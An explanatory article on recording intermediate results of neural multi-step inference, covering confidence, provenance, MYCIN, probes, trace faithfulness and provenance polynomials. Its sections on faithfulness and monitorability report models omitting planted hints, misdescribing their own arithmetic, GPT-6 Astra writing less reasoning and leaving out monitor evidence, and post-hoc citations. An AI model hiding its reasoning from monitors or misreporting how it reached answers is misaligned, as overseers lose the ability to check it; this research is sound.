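# Inspectable intermediate results in multi-step neural inference: confidence, provenance and provisional status

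## What a multi-step inference produces before its answer

A multi-step inference is a computation that reaches its answer through a series of smaller conclusions. Each step draws a new conclusion from inputs or earlier results, and any conclusion other than the final answer is an intermediate result. Long division on paper works this way, as do many of the neural networks that now answer questions in mathematics, medicine and programming, though the networks' intermediate results are much harder to access than the lines of a long division.

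An annotated record is a stored list of intermediate results. Each entry holds a conclusion, a confidence value from 0 to 1, the conclusion's provenance (the inputs, earlier results and operations behind it), and a status label of provisional, final or withdrawn. Engineers use these records mainly to find the step where the reasoning behind a wrong answer failed and to decide when a system has reasoned for long enough.

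In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-32B a school problem in which the ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7 to 11 and total 162, and asked how old Allen will be in ten years. The ratio makes 18 shares, so one share is 162 ÷ 18 = 9 years. Allen has 11 shares, so he is 99 now and will be 109 in ten years. The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school problems introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). These problems take two to eight steps and mostly need only basic arithmetic, so it is easy to agree on what the intermediate results are, which is open to dispute on most other tasks.

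### Models, hidden states, traces and agents

A neural network is a program that learns its task from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. It consists of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Inference is the use of the network after training.

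A language model is a neural network that continues text. It handles the text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks; for the Claude models, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a model produces a single token. The network turns a text of m tokens into a table of numbers with one row per token and d columns, where d is a fixed width chosen by the designers. It then multiplies the last row by a large matrix that has one row for every token in the vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, to give each candidate a score. The scores become probabilities, and a procedure called the decoder picks one token, which is added to the text. The whole calculation then runs again with m + 1 tokens.

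The rows of that table are hidden states, each a list of d numbers. The network produces one for every token position after every layer, so a 1,000-token text in a 60-layer network produces 60,000 of them. Whatever the network has worked out at some point in the text must be somewhere in these lists, but it isn't labeled. If the number 99 is present while the model works on the ages problem, nothing in the hidden states marks it as an age, as Allen's age, or as a value to which ten must still be added.

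A reasoning model is a language model that writes a chain-of-thought trace before it answers. The trace is free text in which the model works on the problem, and it ends with a special marker. Each token becomes input for the tokens after it, so every later step can use a result that the model has written down. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes the trace as "for now the main window onto an AI's reasoning". However, a trace can misrepresent the computation behind an answer, and it is often long. On the ages problem, Qwen3-32B wrote 1,060 tokens, although the arithmetic fits in one line, and it gave several wrong answers when Dong and his co-authors interrupted it early.

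An agent is a language model inside a loop that lets it act. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate one round of the loop with a refund dispute. At the start, the state holds the customer's goal, the conversation, the refund policy, the available tools and the current contents of the order database. The software assembles an input from this state, and the model writes an output. The software extracts an action, such as a database query, from the output and runs it. It then adds the result to the state, and the next round begins.

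Agents are easier to log than bare models because every tool call is a separate event with definite arguments and a definite result. But a conclusion the model reaches between calls, such as that a customer qualifies for a refund, exists only as a sentence in the conversation, if it is written down at all. In *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, Rosen and Rosen (2026) consider it a structural weakness of agent loops that later work depends on earlier work while the dependencies stay buried in the conversation history. They propose storing each intermediate result as a unit with an identity, a type and a provenance.

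### Programs whose steps were already entries

The idea is much older than language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, the leading form of applied AI was the expert system, a program that reasoned with if-then rules taken from human specialists. One of the best documented is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections and is the subject of Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984). *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter of that book by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the "history tree" MYCIN built as a record of each consultation. Each node represented a goal, such as identifying an organism, and listed the rules MYCIN had tried and the questions it had asked the user. For each rule, MYCIN recorded whether the rule had succeeded and, if it had failed, why.

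The user could read this record while the program was still running. In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. The program displays rule 37, which it is trying to apply. Three of the rule's premises already hold: the organism is gram-negative, it is rod-shaped, and it can grow with or without oxygen. The premise about the hospital is still open. If the patient did not catch the infection there, the rule concludes with a certainty factor of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. The user then types HOW to learn where the premise about oxygen came from, and the program displays rule 27, also with a certainty factor of 0.8. For the gram stain, HOW returns "You said so" and the number of the question the user had answered.

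MYCIN provided, in some form, everything an annotated record needs: conclusions, numbers for their strength, their sources, and a division between what the program had established and what it had not. It could do so because its designers had built it out of steps that a doctor could read. TEIRESIAS, the program that supplied explanations for MYCIN, depended heavily on this design. *Explanation* (1980), a draft chapter on TEIRESIAS, describes a procedure in which designers choose the operation that counts as one unit of behaviour, make the program write a history at that level of detail, choose a framework for reading the history, and write a second program to interpret it. For MYCIN, the unit was the invocation of a single rule. According to the chapter, the method would probably not carry over to programs that mainly calculate, since a replay of the arithmetic behind a complex electrical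 network "would explain little of the reasoning involved". The chapter also states that nobody could yet add an explanation facility to a finished system, because the designers had to plan for it from the start.

### Getting entries out of a neural network

A language model is hard to inspect because it mainly calculates and nobody designed it to be read. Its smallest steps are multiplications and additions, billions of them for every word, so a complete log of them would be useless. A layer is a larger unit, but it can't always be read as a single step because it can take part in several computations at once. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the network used one path to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to determine its last digit, and then combined the two. It did not carry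 a 1, although the model said it had when the researchers asked how it found the sum.

However, such networks do contain intermediate results. The same researchers asked a model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found internal features that stood for Texas, which the model never wrote, and replaced them with the features for California. The output changed from Austin to Sacramento, so the model had used Texas as an intermediate result. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, the analysis took some hours of human effort and captured only a fraction of the computation. At that rate, nobody could keep such a record for a 1,060-token trace, let alone for a working agent.

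The easiest way to get a record is to ask the model for one. A prompt can instruct the model to list each conclusion as it goes, with its sources and a confidence value. An operator can also interrupt the reasoning. Dong and his co-authors gave the model the question and the first part of its own trace, inserted the closing marker and requested a final answer. They did this on a copy so that the original trace could continue undisturbed. The reply is a provisional answer to the whole question, which makes it a poor substitute for the entries of a record. A model interrupted halfway through the ages problem gives some value for Allen's age in ten years, but not the intermediate result that one share is 9.

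Software can parse a trace the model has already written by cutting the text into pieces and treating each piece as a step, but it is difficult to decide where to cut. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats each sentence as a unit of reasoning. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) cuts at blank lines and uses two other language models to classify the kind of thinking in each piece. These choices give different records of the same trace. The sentence "One share is 9, so Allen is 99" contains two results, while "Wait, let me check that" contains none. Parsing also misses anything the model computed but didn't write down, such as the intermediate result "Texas".

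Researchers can decode information directly from a model's hidden states. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), the researchers had two models write out solutions to GSM8K problems and saved the hidden state at every layer and token, including tokens that state the result of a step, such as the 13 in 16 − 3 = 13. They then inserted a saved state into a fresh run of the same model and let it continue, to see what information the state carried. Researchers more commonly use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from hidden states.

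A probe's failure to find a value is weak evidence that the value is missing. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) tested probes on the simplest possible value, a digit that appears in the question. Merin wrote sets of ten prompts that were identical except for this digit, so any difference between their later hidden states had to come from it. A probe that compared the ten could read the digit at the last token of the prompt with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models, and higher in a fourth. Guessing would give 0.10. Although the digit was therefore present in the hidden states, an ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, scored between 0.12 and 0.27, and no more than 0.52 after training on 45,000 questions.

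A probe's success is ambiguous too. Every token that Merin varied left a readable mark at that same position, even a colour word in an unrelated sentence. Suppose a probe reads 99 from a model's hidden states while the model works on the ages problem. The model may have computed Allen's age, but 99 also follows from 7, 11 and 162, which are all in the question, so the probe may have read those numbers and computed 99 itself. A probe can also read a value at a position where the model doesn't use it. Merin gave a model prompts that ask for the capital of the country in which a certain city lies. At the last token, a probe could identify the country almost perfectly, but replacing the entire hidden state there changed no answers. The model had used the country at an earlier position, where swapping just the part of the hidden state that encoded it changed the answer in 79 percentage points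 more cases than a random swap did.

### The four fields

A complete record for the ages problem might look like this. The confidence values are invented for illustration. Each represents the probability that the conclusion in its row is true.

| Entry | Conclusion | Confidence value | Provenance | Status label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two ages make up 18 shares | 0.99 | ratio 7 to 11 (question); 7 + 11 | provisional |
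| 2 | One share is 9 years | 0.98 | total of 162 (question); entry 1; 162 ÷ 18 | provisional |
| 3 | Allen is 99 now | 0.97 | Allen's 11 shares (question); entry 2; 11 × 9 | provisional |
| 4 | Allen will be 109 in ten years | 0.96 | ten years (question); entry 3; 99 + 10 | final |

Strictly, only the first three rows are intermediate results. The fourth is the answer, and it closes the list.

The conclusion has to make sense on its own. "99" would be a bad entry because it doesn't show whose age it is or at what date. The confidence value also needs a clear definition. A bare 0.97 could be the probability that Allen is 99 or the probability that the model will not revise the figure if it continues reasoning, and the two can be very different. The provenance of entry 3 lists one item from the question, one earlier entry, and the operation that joins them, so anyone who doubts the 99 knows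 which two things to check.

A wrong solution to this problem suggests that the status label is more important than it may look beside the other three. The solution appears in *LEMMA* (2025), a paper on improving models' mathematics by having them learn from errors. It takes 11/18 of 162, gets 99, and gives 99 as the answer. *LEMMA* classes this as a missing step, since the question asks for Allen's age ten years from now. All the arithmetic is correct, and a high confidence value for the statement that Allen is 99 would have been fully justified, but the solution presents an intermediate result as the answer.

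That solution also omits the value of one share and goes straight from the fraction to 99, so a faithful record of it would have no entry 2. The steps in a record belong to a particular run of a particular system, so a textbook derivation added afterwards would not be a record of that run. Someone who opens the record at "Allen is 99 now", perhaps while the model is still working, should be able to find out what the system concluded and from what, how sure the conclusion is and in what sense, and whether anyone, including a later step, may use it yet.

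## How an annotated record differs from a chain-of-thought trace

A model uses its chain-of-thought trace as input while generating further text, so the trace is part of the computation. An annotated record describes the computation from outside, and the model can finish the task without using any of the record's entries unless software copies them into its input.

The two also differ in form:

| | Chain-of-thought trace | Annotated record |
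|---|---|---|
| Unit | None fixed; a step may be a clause or several paragraphs | One entry per intermediate result |
| Text between results | Plans, doubts, repetitions and checks | None |
| Confidence | Occasional words such as "probably" | A number from 0 to 1 with a stated meaning |
| Provenance | Implied by order and wording | Listed in each entry |
| Abandoned results | Remain in the text, often unmarked | Carry the label "withdrawn" |

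Traces started as a way to get better answers. In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye and colleagues trained language models to write the intermediate steps of tasks such as long addition in a "scratchpad" before giving the result. A year later, Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which needs no extra training. They found that a few worked examples in the prompt made large models write out their steps and solve word problems more accurately. Today's reasoning models don't need examples because they learn to write long traces through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dates the company's first convincing results with such models to mid-2023.

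### Cutting a trace into steps

Annotating a trace requires dividing it into steps first, which is harder than choosing between sentences and paragraphs because a model may waver between answers. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* interrupted several models after every sentence of their traces and asked for an answer, producing a sequence of provisional answers for each question. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, the small model Qwen3-4B changed its provisional answer about seven times per trace, often returning to an answer within a few sentences of dropping it.

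The researchers then smoothed the sequences by accepting a new answer only after it had lasted for k sentences in a row. If k is 3 and the provisional answers to the ages problem are 109, 109, 109, 99, 109, 109, 109, the smoothed sequence stays at 109 throughout. Smoothing reduced the average number of changes from 7.15 to 1.64. The traces were the same, so the number of changes depends largely on a rule that the researchers chose.

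If a trace contains a corrected intermediate result, such as "so one share is 8, no, 9", an annotator can list the 8 as a withdrawn entry or leave it out. Leaving it out makes the record easier to read but removes a sign of uncertainty at that point, which could help someone looking for an error.

A model can also write its reasoning as a list from the start. An appendix to *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) describes a format in which every step has a single claim, references to the passages that support it and an optional confidence value. A second model checks each claim, and a program works out the answer from the claims that pass. This is close to an annotated record, although it has no label for provisional results. It also avoids the problem of cutting a trace into steps. However, the format changes what the model writes, so the list describes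 a new run and can't replace a record of an ordinary trace.

### Whether the written steps reflect the computation

An engineer who reads a record as an account of how a system reached its answer assumes that the written steps reflect the computation and that the annotations reflect the steps. A step's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects the computation behind the output.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made its unfaithful claim to have carried a 1 only afterwards, when researchers asked. Chen and colleagues tested traces themselves in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option, such as a remark that an expert favoured it. If a model switched to that option when the hint was present, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet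 mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

These percentages measure how often a model mentions one influence that the experimenters planted, not how faithful its traces are in general. A trace could omit the hint and still report every calculation correctly. The omission is serious for a record, though, because the hint is part of the answer's provenance, and an annotator who has only the trace cannot know that it is missing.

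*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports that Qwen3-4B changed its provisional answer on only 32% of questions and wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. If the model would have given the same answer before writing its first sentence, it can't have first reached that answer by writing the trace.

However, the average covers very different tasks. When Qwen3-4B had to choose a software tool, its answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end in 98% of cases. On the numerical problems, this happened in 19%. Multiple-choice questions also allow lucky guesses, which look like early decisions if the reasoning later confirms them. Text can also be useful without changing the answer. A model that has reached 109 and checks its arithmetic will usually still answer 109, but it would have changed its answer if the check had failed. So the experiment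 shows that models can often answer without much of their trace, but it doesn't show that the trace is false.

The main reply to these doubts is that a model can't bypass the text when it needs the text to solve the problem. An ordinary language model passes each token once through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it writes something. If a calculation needs more, the model has to write a partial result as a token, which then goes through all the layers from the start. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) rely on this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* when they argue that traces offer a valuable but fragile view of how models reason on hard tasks.

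The numerical problems support the reply. Across the six model configurations tested, the answer was fixed from the start in only 8% to 31% of these problems, compared with 50% to 68% of the multiple-choice questions. So the text mattered more where the models had to calculate. Even on much harder benchmarks, though, 32% to 67% of the tokens came after the model last changed its answer.

The standard for a hard task has also risen quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any working. It measured difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), earlier models in the test could solve problems that take a student up to about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that take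 about 40 minutes.

The ages problem would take that student far less than six minutes. A current frontier model therefore doesn't need a trace to solve it, so a tidy derivation of 109 is weak evidence of how the model reached that answer. The argument from necessity is much stronger for a problem that would take a specialist several days, but the steps of such problems are also the hardest for a human reader to check.

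### Whether the annotations reflect the written steps

This assumption is easier to test, because a reader can compare the record with the trace. The most likely error is that an annotator, human or software, makes the reasoning neater than it was, for example by inserting the value of one share as a step in a solution that went straight from the fraction to 99. Every statement in the record would still be true, so checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal the extra step.

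Checking the entries against the evidence doesn't remove this problem. As Karim and colleagues acknowledge about their own audit of written steps, a model could produce a valid-looking trace as a rationalisation. An audit can show that the question supports the claim "Allen is 99 now", but not that the model used that support.

Some annotations have no counterpart in the trace. If a trace contains "Allen is 99" and a second model attaches the value 0.97, nothing in the text can be compared with that number. The number may still be accurate, depending on how the second model arrived at it.

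Even if both assumptions hold, the record may not show how the system reached its answer. Faithful steps with accurate annotations cover only what the model wrote down. The decisive result may be missing from the trace, as "Texas" was when the model named Austin, or the model may fail to use a right result that the trace contains.

### Correct results that a model fails to use

Karim and colleagues give a simple example of a model failing to use a correct intermediate result. They asked it how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry" and had it go through the letters while keeping a count. In short traces, it correctly answered 3. In longer ones, it answered 6 and then 8, although it still listed the letters and kept the count correctly. The 6 was the number of r's in the entire trace. A record of such a run would contain the correct count and a wrong final answer, with no faulty entry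 between them.

They studied this failure more closely with small models and artificial prompts. A typical prompt gave KEY1 as "apple" and, after some meaningless filler, KEY2 as "banana". More filler followed, then a question about the value of KEY1. The filler repeated the wrong word a dozen times to mislead the model. There were about 50 possible words, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time.

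With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 20% of trials. The researchers trained a probe to identify the right word from the last layer's hidden state just before the model answered. In trials where the model chose a wrong word from the list, the probe identified the right one 74% of the time.

The information was therefore available when the model made the error, at least to a probe. The probe did much worse as the task got harder. With 512 tokens of filler, the model got every trial wrong and the probe's score fell to 39%. In a variant that gave one key three successive values and asked for the first, the probe scored 35% at the shorter distance and 12% at the longer one. The weakness also varied between models. Gemma-2-2B, which is smaller than Qwen2.5-3B, answered more than 99% of the KEY1 questions correctly at the shorter distance.

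The researchers then repeated the correct statement, that KEY1 was "apple", every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. This suggests a use for annotated records beyond inspection. Software could copy an entry back into the model's input shortly before the model needs it, so the model doesn't have to retrieve the result from thousands of tokens earlier.

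However, the experiment shows less than that because the researchers supplied the restatement themselves, knowing both the right value and that the question would ask for it. A working system would have to choose which of its many results to repeat, and it might repeat a wrong one. Karim and colleagues designed a condition that restated the wrong word and another that inserted an irrelevant statement in the same format, but they reported results for neither. An irrelevant statement seems unlikely to lead a model to "apple", but the wrong-word condition matters for any system that restates its own conclusions. If a model readily follows the latest restatement, an early mistake in the record could become harder to correct.

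Restating a result also didn't always work. On the variant with three successive values, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy stayed close to zero with 2,048 tokens of filler, because the model had stopped answering with any of the possible words. In a more natural task based on notes, restatement at the same distance raised accuracy from 43% to 60% for the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 82% to 100% for Gemma-2-9b-it. Restatement evidently helps much more when a model gives the right kind of answer but has trouble finding the value than when it no longer gives that kind of answer.

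### Results that a model never writes

When a trace leaves out a result, researchers may still find it in the hidden states, but their success depends on which layer they probe. In the KEY1 experiment with 256 tokens of filler, a probe on a middle layer found the right word in 8% of the errors, compared with 74% for a probe on the last layer. As with the digit in Merin's tests, the low score doesn't prove that the word was absent.

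These probes also had help because the researchers knew the right word for every training example and that it came from a list of about 50. An engineer who wants to log whatever intermediate results a model computes while writing a computer program has neither advantage. A probe can test for a result that somebody has thought of in advance, but it can't produce the list of results that a record needs. Methods that can find unexpected results, such as the analysis that found "Texas", are too slow to produce that list.

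Some newer designs let a model do more of its work in hidden states. One is recurrent depth, or the looped transformer (the transformer is the standard design for language models). Tech Brew explains that such a model repeatedly feeds its internal state back through itself instead of writing out every intermediate step. This weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to write. An ordinary model must produce a token before a partial result can pass through all of its layers again, but a looped model can send the result through the same layers several times without writing anything.

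Every pass still produces hidden states, so researchers can in principle train probes on them. They would face the same difficulties as before, with more computation to search and less text to guide them. A record for such a model might show only the question and a correct answer.

### How readable traces are now

Most research on the readability of traces comes from AI safety, where the purpose is to notice when a model misbehaves. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *Monitoring monitorability*, researchers at OpenAI measured this for traces by giving them to a second model, the monitor, and multiplying the share of bad behaviour it caught by the share of acceptable behaviour it let pass. A monitor that gets both right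 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. One that raises an alarm at every trace scores 0, because it lets nothing pass.

A high score on this measure isn't enough for an annotated record. A trace may show clearly that a model plans to break a rule and still be wrong about how the model calculated a total. But a trace that shows little is also a poor source for a record, so the trend is relevant. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* described monitoring traces as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

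OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) also reported encouraging results. Researchers gave 13 reasoning models more than 13,000 tasks, each combining an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to write it only in lowercase letters. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, even though they often noticed in the trace that they were failing. They complied less when they reasoned for longer. If a model can hardly change the style of its trace on request, it probably can't easily disguise the content either. OpenAI pointed out that this evidence is indirect, because the models were following instructions rather than acting on a reason to hide something.

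The safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which Gizmodo quotes, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), the model appeared to write out less of its thinking. The Stack reports that Astra's traces were often shorter, left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, and were more often empty or nearly empty. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to avoid monitoring, so they don't show how Astra's traces look in everyday use. But when a trace is empty, parsing it can't produce a useful record.

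In September 2026, researchers argued publicly about the cause of the drop. News reports had said that Astra used recurrent depth, which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, called potentially "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI said it was confident that architectural changes had not caused the drop, and linked it to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without first putting its reasoning into words.

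The two sides were closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki and people from Redwood Research co-wrote the 2025 paper that called traces a fragile opportunity. In his essay, Pachocki wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing", a line that the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* highlights. According to Fortune (2026), several of the alarmed experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might adopt looped designs and take them further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

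OpenAI's next study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), looked at causes more systematically by examining how well models reason without a trace and how well they can control one. It found that models reason better without a trace when their base model, the network before any specialised training, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token; a value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a trace. The paper describes its two measures as imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

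The link with perplexity is a particular problem because lowering perplexity is one of the main aims of training a language model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, by the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026), presents further evidence of a strong correlation and calls on all the leading laboratories to publish their figures. If the correlation holds, ordinary progress will make traces less necessary, even if no company adopts a looped design.

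OpenAI's researchers have reported conflicting effects of reinforcement learning on the ability to control a trace. In March, they found that this ability fell by more than a factor of ten while one model trained. In November, they found that reinforcement learning can increase it. The March result came from a small open model trained on mathematics, so it may not apply to the larger systems that companies sell.

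AISI's tests point in the same direction as the November study. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, although they still could not easily keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models leave content out without being told to.

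Training can also damage traces accidentally. If a grader has access to the trace when assigning a reward, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how graders were given access to traces in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

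Training can also improve traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra training stage that rewards a trace for being informative about the model's output. The paper measures this as mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y | T), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y and H(Y | T) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the trace T. If four outputs are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A trace that identifies the output removes both bits, and one that fits all four equally well removes none. This training stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

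The researchers tried this on three models whose traces they had made less informative in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged traces, the training made the trace more relevant to the final answer. That would help with traces that have little connection to what the model ends up doing. It wouldn't necessarily supply the entries of a record, because a trace can have high mutual information with the output without containing any intermediate results. For the ages problem, a trace consisting only of "Allen will be 109" would predict the answer perfectly but leave out both the 9 and the 99.

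## Recording what a result was derived from

The provenance of an intermediate result should record which inputs the result rests on, how the step combined them, and who or what carried out the step. The sample entry for "Allen is 99 now" includes the first two but doesn't name Qwen3-32B, the model that did the multiplication. Someone who learns that a calculator program had a bug needs to know what carried out each step to find every result that came from the program.

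The best-known general format for this information is *PROV-DM* (2013), a data model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). It has three basic types. An entity is anything whose origin someone wants to describe, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a running program. For example, "Allen is 99 now" is an entity, the multiplication that generated it from two other entities is an activity, and Qwen3-32B is the agent.

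W3C's PROV-DM has separate relations for use and derivation, because a product doesn't derive from everything its maker used. If a painter mixes a paint while working on a picture but never applies it to the canvas, the activity used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. Derivation also requires some influence of the old entity on the new one, and W3C doesn't specify how to establish that influence. In a language model, each new token can draw on all the text before it, including abandoned attempts and irrelevant remarks, so a record of use alone would give every conclusion in a trace nearly the same provenance.

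PROV-DM treats a corrected result as a new entity, so if a model changes the value of one share from 8 to 9, the record keeps both values and links the 9 to the 8 as a revision. PROV-DM can also describe where a provenance description came from, so a record can show whether the reasoning model, a second model or a logging program listed the sources of an entry.

### How the inputs were combined

A list of inputs doesn't show which of them a result could do without. Suppose an agent handling a refund dispute concludes that the customer qualifies. The shop's policy covers items that arrive damaged (A). The customer's photo shows damage (B1), and so does the courier's report (B2). The policy and either piece of evidence are enough, so the provenance of the conclusion is

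A·B1 + A·B2

where the multiplication sign joins inputs that work only together and the plus sign separates alternatives. If the photo turns out to show a different item, B1 becomes 0 and A·B2 remains, so the conclusion stands. If the policy doesn't apply, A becomes 0 and so does the whole expression. The plain list "A, B1, B2" would hide this difference, which software needs when it withdraws the results that depended on a failed premise.

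*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced these expressions, called provenance polynomials, for databases. Each input row gets its own letter. The database multiplies the letters when a query joins two rows, and adds the results when several routes lead to the same output row. In one of the paper's examples, two output rows both derive from input rows r and s, so their lists of inputs are identical, but their polynomials are 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. The query can produce the first row in three ways, two that use r twice and one that uses r and s. That row can therefore still be derived if s proves unreliable but not if r does, and the reverse is true of the other row.

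A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the familiar laws of arithmetic, without subtraction. The same polynomial can be used to answer different questions, depending on which semiring supplies the values. Replacing the letters with "true" and "false" shows whether the output still exists after some inputs are removed. Replacing them with whole numbers gives the number of copies of the output. If the input table holds five copies of r and one of s, then 2r² + rs gives 2 × 25 + 5 × 1 = 55 copies. Probabilities need more care because the two routes to the refund share the input A.

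Simpler kinds of provenance lose this structure. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) gives an example with the provenance x₁x₂ + x₁x₃, the same form as the refund's. Under lineage, the least detailed kind it considers, the expression becomes x₁x₂x₃, which no longer shows that x₂ and x₃ were alternatives.

Researchers now apply the polynomials to AI agents that write database queries. In *Data Flow Control*, Summers and Wu (2026) describe an agent that prepares a tax return under a rule that every expense it enters must derive from an actual receipt. The database enforces the rule, so the agent can't bypass it. They found that such rules mustn't depend on how a polynomial is written. A database may compute the same output as t₁·s₁ + t₁·s₂ or as t₁·(s₁ + s₂), which are equal, although the first contains four letters and the second three. They therefore apply the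 rules to the separate products that remain after multiplying out.

Conclusions that rest on the absence of something are harder to handle. A refund may require that the shop has not already paid one, and the evidence for this is that the database has no record of such a payment. Summers and Wu note that researchers haven't agreed on how to extend the polynomials to such cases.

Language models pose a more basic difficulty. A database can record its operations because it carries them out one by one. But when a model's trace mentions both the photo and the courier's report, it doesn't show whether the model needed both (A·B1·B2) or would have accepted either. Finding out requires rerunning the step with some inputs removed. Removing one input at a time isn't enough. If the agent needs only one of the two, it still approves the refund when either is missing, so each looks irrelevant. Testing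 every combination of ten inputs takes 1,024 runs.

### Declared and causal provenance

A step's declared provenance is the set of sources it cites, and its causal provenance is the set of sources without which its conclusion would have been different. The two can differ even when every citation is accurate. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes how a model may recall an answer from its training and then cite a document that confirms the answer but that the model didn't use to reach it. In the same way, a model that had memorised the answer 109 could correctly cite the ratio and the total without using either.

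Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citations can be shifted to a different source. They gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a question and five numbered passages, and told it to end every sentence of its answer with one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from one of the model's sentences into a passage the sentence did not cite, and asked again. When asked who plays the Joker in a Batman film, the model first named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still among the passages.

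The citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Without the added words, the model's citations did not move, because the researchers had removed all randomness from its output. They also tested three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited detectably more faithfully, and one was slightly worse. The study would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller improvement.

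Khan and Bhuyan interpret a moved citation as a sign that the model writes its answer first and then searches for a matching passage. Their other explanation is that once the words are in the summary, the model may cite it simply because it was instructed to answer from the passages, but they did not check individual cases by hand to see how often this applied. In either case, a few matching words can determine which source a model cites, so a reader who finds a claim's wording in the cited passage has learned little about where the claim came from.

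Training can improve declared provenance if the reward depends on it. *RSAT* (2026) trained small models to answer questions about tables and cite the cells behind each step. With a reward for faithful citations, two models scored 0.977 and 0.972 on the paper's measure of faithfulness. Without that reward, they scored 0.117 and 0.031. Their output was still perfectly formatted and cited cells that existed, so a program that checks only format would have accepted all of it, but the choice of cells was essentially random.

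Researchers can measure causal provenance by removing a source and seeing what changes. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave a model ten documents and asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American, and it cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. They then removed each document in turn. By their measure, one of the two cited documents had only weak influence, while seven of the eight uncited ones were influential.

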